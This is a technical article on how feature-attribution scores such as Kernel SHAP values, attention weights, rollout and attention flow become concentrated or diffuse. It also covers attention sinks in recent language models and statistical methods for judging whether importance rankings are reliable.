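On the probability scale, the baseline is 0.018. The first input alone raises it to 0.88, the second alone raises it to 0.27, and together they raise it to 0.993. The first input adds 0.86 if it comes on first and 0.72 if it comes on second, for an average of 0.79. The second input adds 0.25 if it comes on first and 0.11 if it comes on second, for an average of 0.18. The first input now gets 81% of the credit and the second gets 19%.

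| Effects on the logit | Logit shares | Probability shares | Effective number, logit → probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 67%, 33% | 81%, 19% | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| 6 and 12 | 33%, 67% | 44%, 56% | 1.9 → 2.0 |

In the first row, the probability scale makes the scores more concentrated because only the stronger input can push the prediction past 50% by itself. In the second row, either input can do so, and whichever is added second changes the prediction little. This is close to an OR, so the scores are nearly equal.

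Kernel SHAP explains whatever number the user's prediction function returns, which for a classifier is often a probability. The SHAP package's documentation describes a "logit" option that converts the scores to the logit scale. With this option, SHAP averages the background predictions as probabilities and then converts the average to a logit. The resulting scores can differ from those obtained by explaining the logit directly, because the logit of an average isn't the average of the logits.

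A model with several classes has a separate list of Shapley values for each class. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues proved from the axioms that the scores for one output can't depend on another output. Combining the lists can hide how concentrated they are. The *KernelSHAP* page in Seldon's documentation for the explanation library Alibi gives an example with four inputs and three classes. The effective numbers of inputs for the three classes are 2.9, 3.4 and 3.5. Alibi also returns an overall ranking that sums the absolute scores across classes, and its effective number is 3.8, close to the maximum of 4. The combined list is flatter because the classes have different top inputs.

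### Zeros added by the software

Kernel SHAP can also concentrate scores by selecting a few inputs and setting the rest to zero. It estimates Shapley values by regression. The software evaluates $v(S)$ for many subsets, then fits a linear model that predicts $v(S)$ from which inputs are present. Each subset that is neither empty nor full has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

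The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. Sarpong and Commey explain that the software therefore enforces the outputs for these two sets as exact constraints. If the regression uses all subsets, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

With many inputs, the software can evaluate only a small fraction of the subsets. It can then use a lasso to choose which inputs to keep, and estimate scores only for those. SHAP's documentation lists several settings for this step, including "num_features(10)", which keeps ten inputs and has been the default since version 0.47.0 (March 2025). SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list no later change to this default through version 0.52.0 (May 2026).

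Suppose each of the 200 words in a text adds 1 to the output. Every Shapley value is 1, and the effective number is 200. With the default setting, at most ten words get a non-zero score, but the scores must still sum to 200. The non-zero scores therefore average at least 20, and the effective number can't exceed 10. A user who doesn't know about the setting would conclude that the model relied on no more than ten of the 200 words.

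The older default, "auto", selected inputs only when the software had evaluated less than 20% of the possible subsets. It used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances accuracy against the number of inputs kept. With the standard number of samples, $2n + 2{,}048$, "auto" began selecting when there were 14 inputs. Seldon's documentation still gives "auto" as Alibi's default, so two analysts who both report "Kernel SHAP with default settings" may have used different rules.

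In *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays*, Bindal, Karan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the important scenes in a screenplay from 888 linguistic features combined with a text embedding. They used Kernel SHAP to find which features the model relied on, and kept only the top 50 to help the estimates converge and to focus on the most important features.

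For any one scene, this limit sets the scores of at least 838 of the 888 features to zero. The Gini index is then at least 0.94, even if the other 50 scores are equal. Bindal and colleagues report that SHAP points to "a small set of interpretable features", but the limit guarantees a fairly small set for each scene. Their ranking of the top ten features is less vulnerable because it averages absolute scores over many scenes, and different scenes can keep different features.

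In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) turned selection off to explain a random forest that uses 12 inputs, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel's reason was that exact zeros would create ties in the rankings and break the rule that scores sum to the output minus the baseline. The paper describes the default as AIC-based, which matches the older versions. With 1,500 samples out of 4,096 possible subsets, the older default would have kept all 12 inputs anyway, but the current one would have dropped at least two.

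### Sampling error

Without selection, sampling error tends to make the scores look flatter, as noise does with gradients. Selection can remove small scores that are only error, but it does harm when many small scores are real, as in the 200-word text.

The estimation method also affects which inputs get spurious scores. If the software switches inputs on in random orders and averages the changes, an input that never affects $v$ gets exactly zero, however few orders are sampled. Kernel SHAP's regression can give the same input a small non-zero score, because its presence may coincide by chance with larger outputs in the sampled subsets.

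An analyst can measure the sampling error by rerunning the explanation with a different random seed. Patel did this and compared the resulting changes in the age score with the effect of a routine data-processing choice, rounding ages to 3, 5 or 10 possible values before giving them to the forest. Rounding changed the age score by more than the sampling error in all six versions of the test, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59. But it had little effect on the order of the features, and the top three usually stayed the same.

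Sampling error was therefore small, but estimating scores for 12 inputs is easy. At the SHAP package's default setting, a model with 888 inputs would get 3,824 samples, only about four for each score the regression must estimate. ModelOriented's R package kernelshap handles larger problems by sampling until the standard errors are small enough, which makes it easier to tell whether many small scores reflect real contributions or sampling error.

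### Grouping tokens and columns

Shapley values also depend on what you choose to count as one input. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains both "not" and "disappointing", and 0 otherwise, and that it splits "disappointing" into three word pieces. If each piece counts as a separate input, this is an AND of four inputs and each gets 25% of the credit, so "disappointing" gets 75% in total and "not" gets 25%. If each word counts as one input, they get 50% each. Splitting a word into more pieces can therefore raise its total score even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

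The same problem arises in tables when one column becomes many. In Patel's data, giving each category its own column would turn occupation into 15 columns and the 12 original inputs into 106. Patel therefore explained the 12 original inputs and left the conversion inside the model. According to Seldon's documentation, the columns can either be grouped in advance or have their scores summed afterwards, but summing takes longer. The two methods can also give different scores when the columns interact with other inputs, as the example of "disappointing" shows.

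Owen values, which the SHAP package also supports, are a compromise. They use only the orders in which the members of a group are turned on consecutively. In the example, "not" is last in half of these orders and gets 1/2. Each of the three pieces of "disappointing" gets 1/6, so the whole word also gets 1/2, and the analyst still sees a score for each piece.

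## Why attention weights spread, and when they collapse onto one token

Softmax attention gives some weight to every unmasked token, because each weight is an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, and an exponential is never zero. Shapley values, by contrast, are exactly zero for inputs that don't affect the model's output. An attention weight is exactly zero only when a mask sets its logit to minus infinity. Models that generate text use such a mask to keep earlier positions from attending to later tokens.

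The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 4 above another's gets $e^4$, or about 55 times, its weight. But if one token is 4 above *all* the others, its share also depends on how many others there are:

$$\alpha_{\text{top}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + (n - 1)}$$

| Tokens | Weight of the top token | Effective number | Normalised entropy |
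|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 36% | 37 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 856 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 9,838 | 0.998 |

The top token's weight is larger than each other token's by the same factor in every row, but the other tokens' combined weight grows with their number. To keep 86% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, the top token would need a score lead of 8.7 instead of 4.

### The dispersion theorem

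Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this effect dispersion and prove that it eventually reaches every softmax head of a certain kind. They start with a bound. If all $n$ logits lie between $m$ and $M$, and $\delta = M - m$ is their spread, then every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta} \le \alpha_k \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta}$$

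The upper bound holds because the numerator is at most $e^M$ and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$. The lower bound holds because the numerator is at least $e^m$ and each term in the denominator is at most $e^M$. If the spread stays within a fixed limit as the text gets longer, all the weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

The theorem says that the spread does stay within a limit under these conditions:

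- the input tokens come from a finite vocabulary;
- every layer is a continuous function;
- the head attends to all tokens;
- the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits, is above zero.

Because the vocabulary is finite, its embeddings have a maximum length. Continuous layers keep bounded vectors bounded. Attention does too, because it outputs a weighted average, which can't be longer than the longest vector it averages. The queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay bounded however long the text is.

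*SEMA* (Tran, Xue and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to attention that replaces the exponential with another continuous positive function. It also shows that the theorem fails without bounded logits. If the logit of the $j$-th key is $\ln(1/j^2)$, the first key keeps more than 60% of the weight at any length. Something similar happens with ALiBi, a way of encoding word order used in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025). ALiBi lowers each logit in proportion to the token's distance from the query. If it subtracts 0.5 per position and the tokens are otherwise equal, the nearest one keeps at least 39% of the weight, even in a text of a million tokens.

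The dispersion theorem proves only that each weight falls below any threshold you choose as the number of tokens $n$ grows. The weights need not become equal, although Tran and colleagues describe dispersion that way. Suppose half the tokens have a logit of 2 and the other half 0. At every length, each token in the first half gets 7.4 times as much weight as each token in the second, the Gini index is 0.38, and the effective number of tokens is 72% of $n$. Normalised entropy still slowly approaches 1, because entropy stays 0.33 below its maximum, $\ln n$, while that maximum grows. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that softmax's normalised entropy always approaches 1 when the logits are bounded, but the weights can still be quite unequal.

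### How soon it happens

The theorem concerns a limit, so whether it matters for a given text depends on the spread of the logits. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The average spread across its heads was 5.7, and the largest was 14.8. A head with the average spread has to be fairly diffuse on this file, because it can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one token. The head with the largest spread could put 99.8% on one token.

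In a sentence of 20 tokens, a spread of 5.7 between the highest and lowest logits lets one token receive up to 94% of the attention. Dispersion is therefore a poor explanation for flat attention over a short film review, but a much better one for a long document.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of at most 16 items. As the sets grew, the head's weights flattened out, and accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever entropy was high raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Flat weights explain only part of the drop in accuracy, since the wrong item is also more likely to have the highest logit in larger sets, and a lower temperature can't fix that.

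Many heads are sharp on texts of ordinary length. Veličković and colleagues list several types that other researchers have identified, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. They also show what sharpness requires. The spread can't exceed

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i \|x_i\|$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the most that the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, $y$ is the vector that supplies the query, and the $x_i$ supply the keys. Most transformers normalise these vectors, which limits their lengths, so a sharp head needs large query or key matrices.

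### Averaging over heads

An analyst who averages the heads before drawing a heat map can make sharp attention look flat. If $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(K)}$ are the weights from $K$ heads, then

$$H\Big(\frac1K\sum_h p^{(h)}\Big) \ge \frac1K\sum_h H\big(p^{(h)}\big)$$

The entropy of attention weights averaged over heads is at least the average of the heads' entropies. If twelve heads each put all their weight on a different one of twelve tokens, every head has an effective number of 1, but their average gives each token 1/12 and has an effective number of 12. Taking the maximum over heads also scores all the tokens equally, because every token's maximum is 1.

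How much the entropy rises depends on how much the heads' weights differ. If all twelve heads put their weight on the same token, the average is as sharp as each head. The average can also be sharper than the flattest head, as when two heads with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ over two tokens average to $(0.75, 0.25)$.

The same inequality applies to averages over positions, layers or examples. A flat averaged map is therefore weak evidence that the individual heads are flat. Measuring each head's entropy before averaging would show whether they are. Some explanation methods learn how much weight to give each head instead of weighting them equally.

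### Mixing between layers

Attention weights can also flatten because successive layers mix information between tokens, which makes their vectors more alike. If all the keys were identical, the logits would be equal for any query and the weights would be exactly even. Abnar and Zuidema give this kind of explanation for the nearly uniform attention above the third layer of their verb-number model.

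A prediction can depend on one word even when an upper layer spreads its attention evenly. If an earlier layer has copied "superb" into all six positions of the review, averaging the positions equally recovers the word just as well as attending only to the sixth.

Attention rollout can turn sharp attention into flat scores. Suppose 64 tokens are arranged in a circle, and each position attends only to the token 1 place ahead in the first layer, 2 places ahead in the second, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the next four. Each layer's attention has an effective number of 1. But rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, so every layer splits the weight equally between the position itself and one other. The number of tokens reached doubles with each layer, and after six layers each of the 64 tokens has a score of exactly 1/64.

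Biccari and colleagues measured a related effect in their age-prediction models. They averaged rollout matrices over the test data and compared the rows, each of which gives the source weights for one output position. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows and is 0 when all rows are identical. It fell from 0.17 in models with three layers to 0.0008 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty, although accuracy hardly changed with depth. In the deep models, every row therefore gives the analyst almost the same source weights.

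Biccari and colleagues stress that identical rows can still be uneven. Training made the scores only slightly less even. The average row differed from an even split by a total of 0.13 to 0.16 in the trained models, compared with 0.02 in untrained ones. With 72 input variables, a total difference of 0.16 implies an effective number of at least 60.

Abnar and Zuidema found the opposite tendency in their six-layer model, where rollout became more distinct in the higher layers even though raw attention there was flat. The two results are consistent if the early layers of their model concentrate attention on the same few tokens. The flat upper layers then average rows that all have high weights on those tokens, so the weights stay high in the rollout.

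Rollout can collapse onto one token. In a model that generates text, the first token can attend only to itself, so any weight that rollout traces back to the first token stays there. If every later position gives the first token half its attention, each layer moves a quarter of the remaining weight to it. The first token then has 82% of the last position's rollout weight after six layers and 97% after twelve. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in such models and recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

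### Attention flow and Shapley values

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities. Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, while flow limits the path to its smallest weight. Ignoring residual connections, a path with three weights of 0.9 counts for 5.8 times as much as a path with three weights of 0.5 under rollout, but only 1.8 times as much under flow.

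In their examples, attention flow spread its weight across the most attended tokens, while attention rollout was more focused. At the last layer, flow's flatter scores were no worse than rollout's. Their rank correlation with input gradients was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for rollout, and the two methods agreed about equally well with the results of blanking out tokens.

Attention flow can also look more concentrated than raw attention. In a student project, *Are Attention Flows All You Need?*, Bosschieter computed flow for one DistilBERT head in each layer and found it concentrated at a few positions, possibly because a path needs high weights in every layer to carry much flow. However, the project tested this on only one seven-token input.

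In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that plain attention weights can't be Shapley values for any choice of $v(S)$, unless every token receives the same total attention. They take $v(S)$ to be the total attention that the tokens in $S$ give out, because Shapley values must sum to $v$ for the full set. A token's outgoing weights sum to 1, so adding it to any set raises $v$ by 1, and its Shapley value must be 1. The attention that tokens *receive* varies, so it can't equal 1 for every token. They rule out rollout by the same argument.

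"Attention Flows Are Shapley Value Explanations" argues that a token's attention flow is its Shapley value, provided that all the tokens come from one layer. Here $v(S)$ is the part of the total flow that passes through the tokens in $S$. Blocking one token removes its own flow and doesn't change the flow through the others, so the token adds the same amount to every set, and that amount is its Shapley value.

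The contrast between flow and attention weights is weaker than it sounds. Any list of scores consists of Shapley values for the function $v$ that adds up the scores of the tokens in $S$. The proof that flows are Shapley values uses a function of this kind, because it computes the flow once and doesn't recompute it for smaller sets. The proof that attention weights are not Shapley values assumes that removing a token redistributes all the attention among the remaining tokens. If it held the weights fixed, as the other proof does with the flow, they would be Shapley values too. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends flow to models that generate text, calls the correspondence with Shapley values trivial.

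Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found a different problem, which bears directly on concentration. A network can have many maximum flows. Suppose a position in a middle layer receives a flow of 0.4 and has a pipe of capacity 0.5 to each of two input tokens. It can send 0.4 to the first token and nothing to the second, or 0.2 to each, and both flows are maximal. The effective number is 1 in one case and 2 in the other, and only the algorithm decides which. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a term that penalises flows close to zero or to a pipe's capacity, which leaves a single solution. In this example it would split the flow evenly. (Abnar and Zuidema's version avoids the ambiguity by computing each token's maximum separately, so both tokens would score 0.4.)

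Even when the flow is unique, these Shapley values divide up the total flow, not the model's output, so there is no reason to expect them to be as concentrated as SHAP scores for the same text.

### Small value vectors and cancellation

A large attention weight contributes little if the value vector it multiplies is short, so Kobayashi and colleagues measured both the weights and the vector lengths in BERT on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. They measured each value vector's length after the head's output projection.

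BERT's classification token, separator tokens and punctuation received large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that gave them more weight tended to give them shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

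In BERT, more common words also tended to have shorter value vectors, which reduces their contribution. Frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Attention weights can therefore spread over words like "the" and "was" even when those words contribute little.

Multiplying attention weights by vector length doesn't always make the scores more concentrated. If a separator token has most of the attention but a tiny vector, the multiplication removes the biggest peak, and the resulting scores may be flatter than the original weights.

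Scoring tokens by vector length also ignores direction. If two tokens have equal weights and exactly opposite value vectors, their contributions to the head's output cancel, but each still gets a high score if its vector is long. The signed value scores in the six-word review avoid this problem.

### Attention sinks

Separators in BERT are an early example of an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than others and carries little information. In Llama and similar language models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. In vision transformers, the sinks are usually background patches.

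One way to find sinks is to add up the attention each token receives and flag any total above a large multiple of the average. Su and colleagues mention a multiple of 1,000. In a text of $n$ tokens, the average total is always 1, because each position's attention weights sum to 1, and no token can receive more than $n$. With that threshold, no token can be flagged in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, even if one token receives all the attention.

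The leading explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to assign its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. A token with a small value vector can take this weight with little effect on the output, and in a model that generates text, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Kobayashi and colleagues' results support this account for BERT. If we add a sink with a value score of 0 to the earlier six-word review, and it takes 80% of the attention, the head's output falls from 0.75 to 0.15, though the words keep their relative weights.

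A model can therefore depend heavily on a sink that carries no content. Su and colleagues report that language models processing long streams of text break down if the software discards the first tokens from memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through a few of its 6,144 specialised subnetworks, and removing just three that help produce the sink severely damages its performance.

Attention usually collapses onto the first token at a particular depth. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and later layers attend mostly to the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama-3-8B, attention to the first token jumps at the layer where that token's hidden state (the vector passed between layers) suddenly becomes very long, though its value vector can still be short. Averaging attention over all layers therefore mixes two quite different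 patterns.

### Which current models have sinks

Sinks are still common, but several recent models include parts designed to prevent them. One such part is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the input, so the head can contribute almost nothing regardless of where its attention goes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a separate gate for each head cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%. The evidence covers a model with 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and many newer models are larger and accept longer texts.

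Another remedy adds a learned term to the softmax denominator. This term takes some of the weight but corresponds to no token, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than one. The table combines Su and colleagues' list of remedies with observations from *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026).

| Model | First-token sink, or remedy |
|---|---|
| Llama | at full strength from the first layer measured |
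| Gemma | forms early and strengthens in later layers |
| Qwen3.6 | repeatedly appears and disappears |
| GPT-OSS | learned term; some layers can't see the first token in long texts |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | learned term |
| Qwen3-Next | gates |
| LongCat-Flash | extra training penalty against sinks |

Some layers in GPT-OSS attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token is outside the window, its weight in those layers is zero by design, so the zero isn't evidence that the attention sink has gone. *Before Attention Sinks Form* therefore checks for the sink in the layers that can attend to the whole text.

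### Measuring spread without the sink

Because a sink can hold half the attention, it largely determines any measure of concentration. Let $s$ be the sink's share and $H_{\text{rest}}$ the entropy of the other tokens after rescaling their weights to sum to one. The entropy of the full list is

$$H = h(s) + (1 - s)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(s) = -s\ln s - (1 - s)\ln(1 - s)$$

Suppose 1,000 tokens equally share the attention that doesn't go to the sink. The effective number of tokens is 79 when the sink takes 46.7% of the attention and 870 when it takes 4.8%. A reader comparing these figures would conclude that gating had made attention eleven times more diffuse, even though the weights on the text are equal in both cases. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights gives an effective number of 1,000 for both.

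Removing the sink doesn't always raise the effective number. If the sink has half the attention and a single word has the other half, removing the sink lowers the number from 2 to 1. By the formula, removal raises the number only when $H_{\text{rest}}$ is greater than $h(s)/s$. For a sink with half the attention, the other tokens must have an effective number above 4.

The order in which you average the heads and remove the sink also matters. Suppose one head gives 90% to the sink and 10% to "film", and another gives 10% to the sink and 90% to "superb". Averaging the heads first and then removing the sink leaves "film" with 10% and "superb" with 90%. Removing the sink from each head first and then averaging gives them 50% each. Averaging first is usually better, because removing the sink first counts a nearly inactive head as much as an active one.

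All this applies to the weights after the model has run. Deleting the sink token from the input is different, because the model then computes new weights and its prediction may change.

### Attention with exact zeros

Some models replace softmax with a function that can return zero. Entmax is a family of such functions with a parameter $\alpha$ (here not an attention weight):

$$\mathrm{entmax}_\alpha(z)_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\,z_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

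The threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one, and tokens below it get a weight of exactly zero. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. At $\alpha = 2$ it is sparsemax, the function used in Meister and colleagues' experiments.

Under sparsemax, a token whose logit is 4 above the rest gets 100% of the weight, whether there are 10 tokens or 10,000. More generally, Vasylenko and colleagues prove that adding a token always lowers the softmax weights of the others but leaves their entmax weights unchanged if the new token falls below the entmax threshold.

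Entmax can stay concentrated as the text grows, but it doesn't have to. If the top logit leads by only 0.5 among 1,000 tokens, sparsemax gives it 50% and splits the rest evenly among the other 999. Entmax may also drop tokens that matter, because when logits vary at random, their range tends to widen as the text gets longer. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to scale its logits with length. After training on texts of 64 tokens, their model got 95.3% on a recall task with 65,000 tokens.

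Entmax can set weights to exactly zero, but the weights still sum to one. A head with no relevant token must therefore put weight on an irrelevant one, so exact zeros alone don't remove the reason for an attention sink.

For very long texts, many systems use top-$k$ selection instead. They divide the text into blocks, compare the query with a summary of each block, keep the $k$ best blocks, and apply softmax to the tokens inside them. With 16 blocks of 64 tokens, at most 1,024 tokens get any weight, even in a text of 100,000. Beyond that length, dispersion stops increasing because the number of tokens in the softmax no longer grows.

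In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) object to a fixed $k$ because queries may need different numbers of blocks. Their method chooses the blocks with entmax, so the number can vary by token and by head. It roughly matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of the text.

The zeros from block selection raise the Gini index, as padding does. Even if the 1,024 selected tokens had equal weights, the index over all 100,000 tokens would be 0.99. A zero means only that the system rejected the token's block based on a summary, without comparing the query to the token itself. Another head, or the same head at another position, may select that block, and earlier layers may already have copied the token's content into a selected block.

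## What sharp and flat scores say about the order of importance

The way most readers interpret a list of scores can mislead them, even if the software computed every score correctly. A larger share may not mean a more important input, the model may not have relied on the top-scoring input, and inputs with much lower scores may still matter.

### From shares to importance

Suppose a loan model gives 50 points for a high income, 49 for savings and 1 for a listed phone number, and the bank approves anyone with at least 51 points. An applicant with all three gets 100 points, so the inputs' shares of the score are 50%, 49% and 1%. But savings and the phone number play the same part in the decision, because either one is enough with income, and the two together fall one point short without it. If an analyst computes Shapley values for the decision instead of the points, counting approval as 1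 and rejection as 0, income gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each.

The original shares correctly rank the contributions to the points, but the applicant probably wants to know about the decision. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing every ranking together with the assumptions behind it. Those assumptions include the choice of output, which a reader can't recover from the scores.

The top input may also be one that the model hardly relied on. In the earlier saturation example, the plain gradient gave the entire score to an input with a small effect. Integrated gradients rank the inputs in that example correctly, but a reader who sees only a sharp list can't tell whether saturation produced it.

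Ignoring the rest of the list can even reverse the meaning of an explanation. Suppose a review contains "superb" with a score of +3 and twenty other words with −0.2 each. "Superb" has 43% of the absolute total and fifteen times the score of any other word. Yet the scores sum to −1, so the model predicts a negative review, while an explanation that shows only "superb" suggests a positive one. An easy fix is to add a line for the combined score of everything left out (here, "20 other words: −4").

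### Gaps and noise

Whether a ranking is reliable depends on the gaps between the scores and on how much each score would vary if the analyst computed it again. Suppose two scores differ by $\Delta$, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that they come out in the wrong order is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

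where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now suppose we have two lists of ten inputs and an error of one percentage point. In the sharp list, the top input has a share of 80.2% and the others run from 3.0% down to 1.4% in steps of 0.2 percentage points. In the flat list, the shares run from 10.9% down to 9.1% in the same steps.

| Pair | Gap in points | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
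| Sharp list, 1st and 2nd | 77.2 | practically 0 |
| Sharp list, 2nd and 3rd | 0.2 | 44% |
| Flat list, 1st and 2nd | 0.2 | 44% |
| Flat list, 1st and last | 1.8 | 10% |

The sharp list shows which input ranks first but almost nothing else about the order. In the flat list, a tiny change can reverse any two neighbouring inputs, and even the first and last inputs swap places in one run out of ten.

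A sharp list doesn't always have a clear top input. With shares of 48%, 47% and 5%, the effective number of inputs is only 2.4, but the top two would come out in the wrong order 24% of the time.

Such errors are common in practice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same models five times, each time using a new sample of 100 background rows to fill in the absent features. For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset of borrowers, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the usual leading feature came first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

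The scores barely moved. Hwang and colleagues compared the changes with thresholds derived from randomly varied artificial scores and rankings. The distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded its threshold. For the same transformer, the change in the set of top three features exceeded its threshold in 49% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, and in 24% to 30% on the other three datasets. Unlike the count of changes in the top feature, these percentages depend on how the researchers set up the artificial rankings.

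They suggest that the rankings are unstable because the scores are close, so a small change can reorder the list. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations. They also found unstable rankings for predictions the model made with over 90% confidence.

Explanations that agree across runs aren't necessarily accurate. Replacing the random background rows with a few cluster averages greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three inputs in 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed by more than the threshold from the top three based on the full training data. The averages define a different background, which changes the Shapley values.

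### Error ranges for ranks

An analyst can give each input a range of possible ranks instead of a single one. *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) does this for overall rankings, which are based on each input's average absolute SHAP value across many cases. The method tests every pair of inputs and counts the results to set each range.

Take income and savings in a sample of 50 loan applicants. For each applicant, subtract the absolute score of savings from that of income. If the differences have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.10, then

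$$t = \frac{0.04}{0.10/\sqrt{50}} = 2.83$$

which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.003. With five features there are ten pairs and two directions, so the analyst runs 20 tests and needs a stricter threshold than usual. Holm's procedure, one of the two corrections that Neuhof and Benjamini use, compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/20$, the next with $\alpha/19$, and so on until one fails. For 90% confidence, $\alpha/20$ is 0.005, so income passes. A mean difference of 0.01 with the same spread would give $t = 0.71$ and leave the pair undecided.

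Suppose the tests show that income beats all four other features, savings beats occupation and postcode, and age beats postcode. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that beat it. Its worst possible rank is five minus the number of features it beats.

| Feature | Beaten by | Beats | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Savings | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
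| Age | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Occupation | 2 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Postcode | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

Age ties with both savings and occupation, but savings ranks above occupation, so the features don't fall into neat tiers. Income, savings and age could each be in the top two. An accurate answer includes all three, which a dashboard with room for only two features can't show.

Neuhof and Benjamini give a real example from a model of bicycle rentals. In samples of 50 observations, one ranking of the features appeared 69.4% of the time and another 29.1%. The two rankings placed the month and the working-day indicator differently. In a second dataset with 118 features, 31 had an importance of exactly zero. Neuhof and Benjamini gave each of them the full range of ranks from 88th to 118th, whereas ordinary sorting would have given each a different rank.

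The method's rank ranges are wider than necessary. In simulations with a 90% coverage target, they covered all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, so the method treats some inputs as tied that more powerful tests would separate. The ranges also account only for uncertainty from the choice of cases and assume that each case's SHAP values are exact.

For a single prediction, the error usually comes from sampling subsets of inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) offer two tests for this situation in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. The first goes down the ranking, checking whether each input scores higher than all those below it, and stops at the first failure. The second checks whether the $K$ highest-scoring inputs belong in the top $K$, in any order. With the shares of 48%, 47% and 5%, an analyst could confirm the top two as a set without being able to say which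 comes first.

These tests correct for the analyst picking the winner after seeing the scores. An input whose score is too high by chance is more likely to rank first, so an ordinary test would overstate the evidence for its rank. Goldwasser and Hooker also give a version that keeps sampling until it can confirm the top inputs. If two inputs have exactly equal Shapley values, however, more sampling will never reveal a true order, and the analyst should report a tie.

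Another approach measures how far the distributions of two scores overlap across repeated runs. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, define a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$, it is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

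They require a distance of at least 0.9, or a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. Neighbours in the flat list are 0.2 standard deviations apart, which gives a distance of only 0.15.

A method is *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top inputs that are all this far apart from each other. The definition doesn't compare the last of these inputs with the next one down, so the last place in the stable part is unconfirmed. Every list is therefore at least 1-stable, and the sharp list above is 2-stable even though another input is almost as likely to rank second.

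Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times per case on four tabular datasets and found that low-ranked features were less clearly separated from each other than top-ranked ones. They could also separate some groups of features more clearly than they could order the features within them. For LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction, the top six features in a dataset of customer departures stood apart from the rest in about 60% of cases, and the top four in only about 30%. They warn that a stable method isn't necessarily faithful to the model, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary scores would be perfectly stable.

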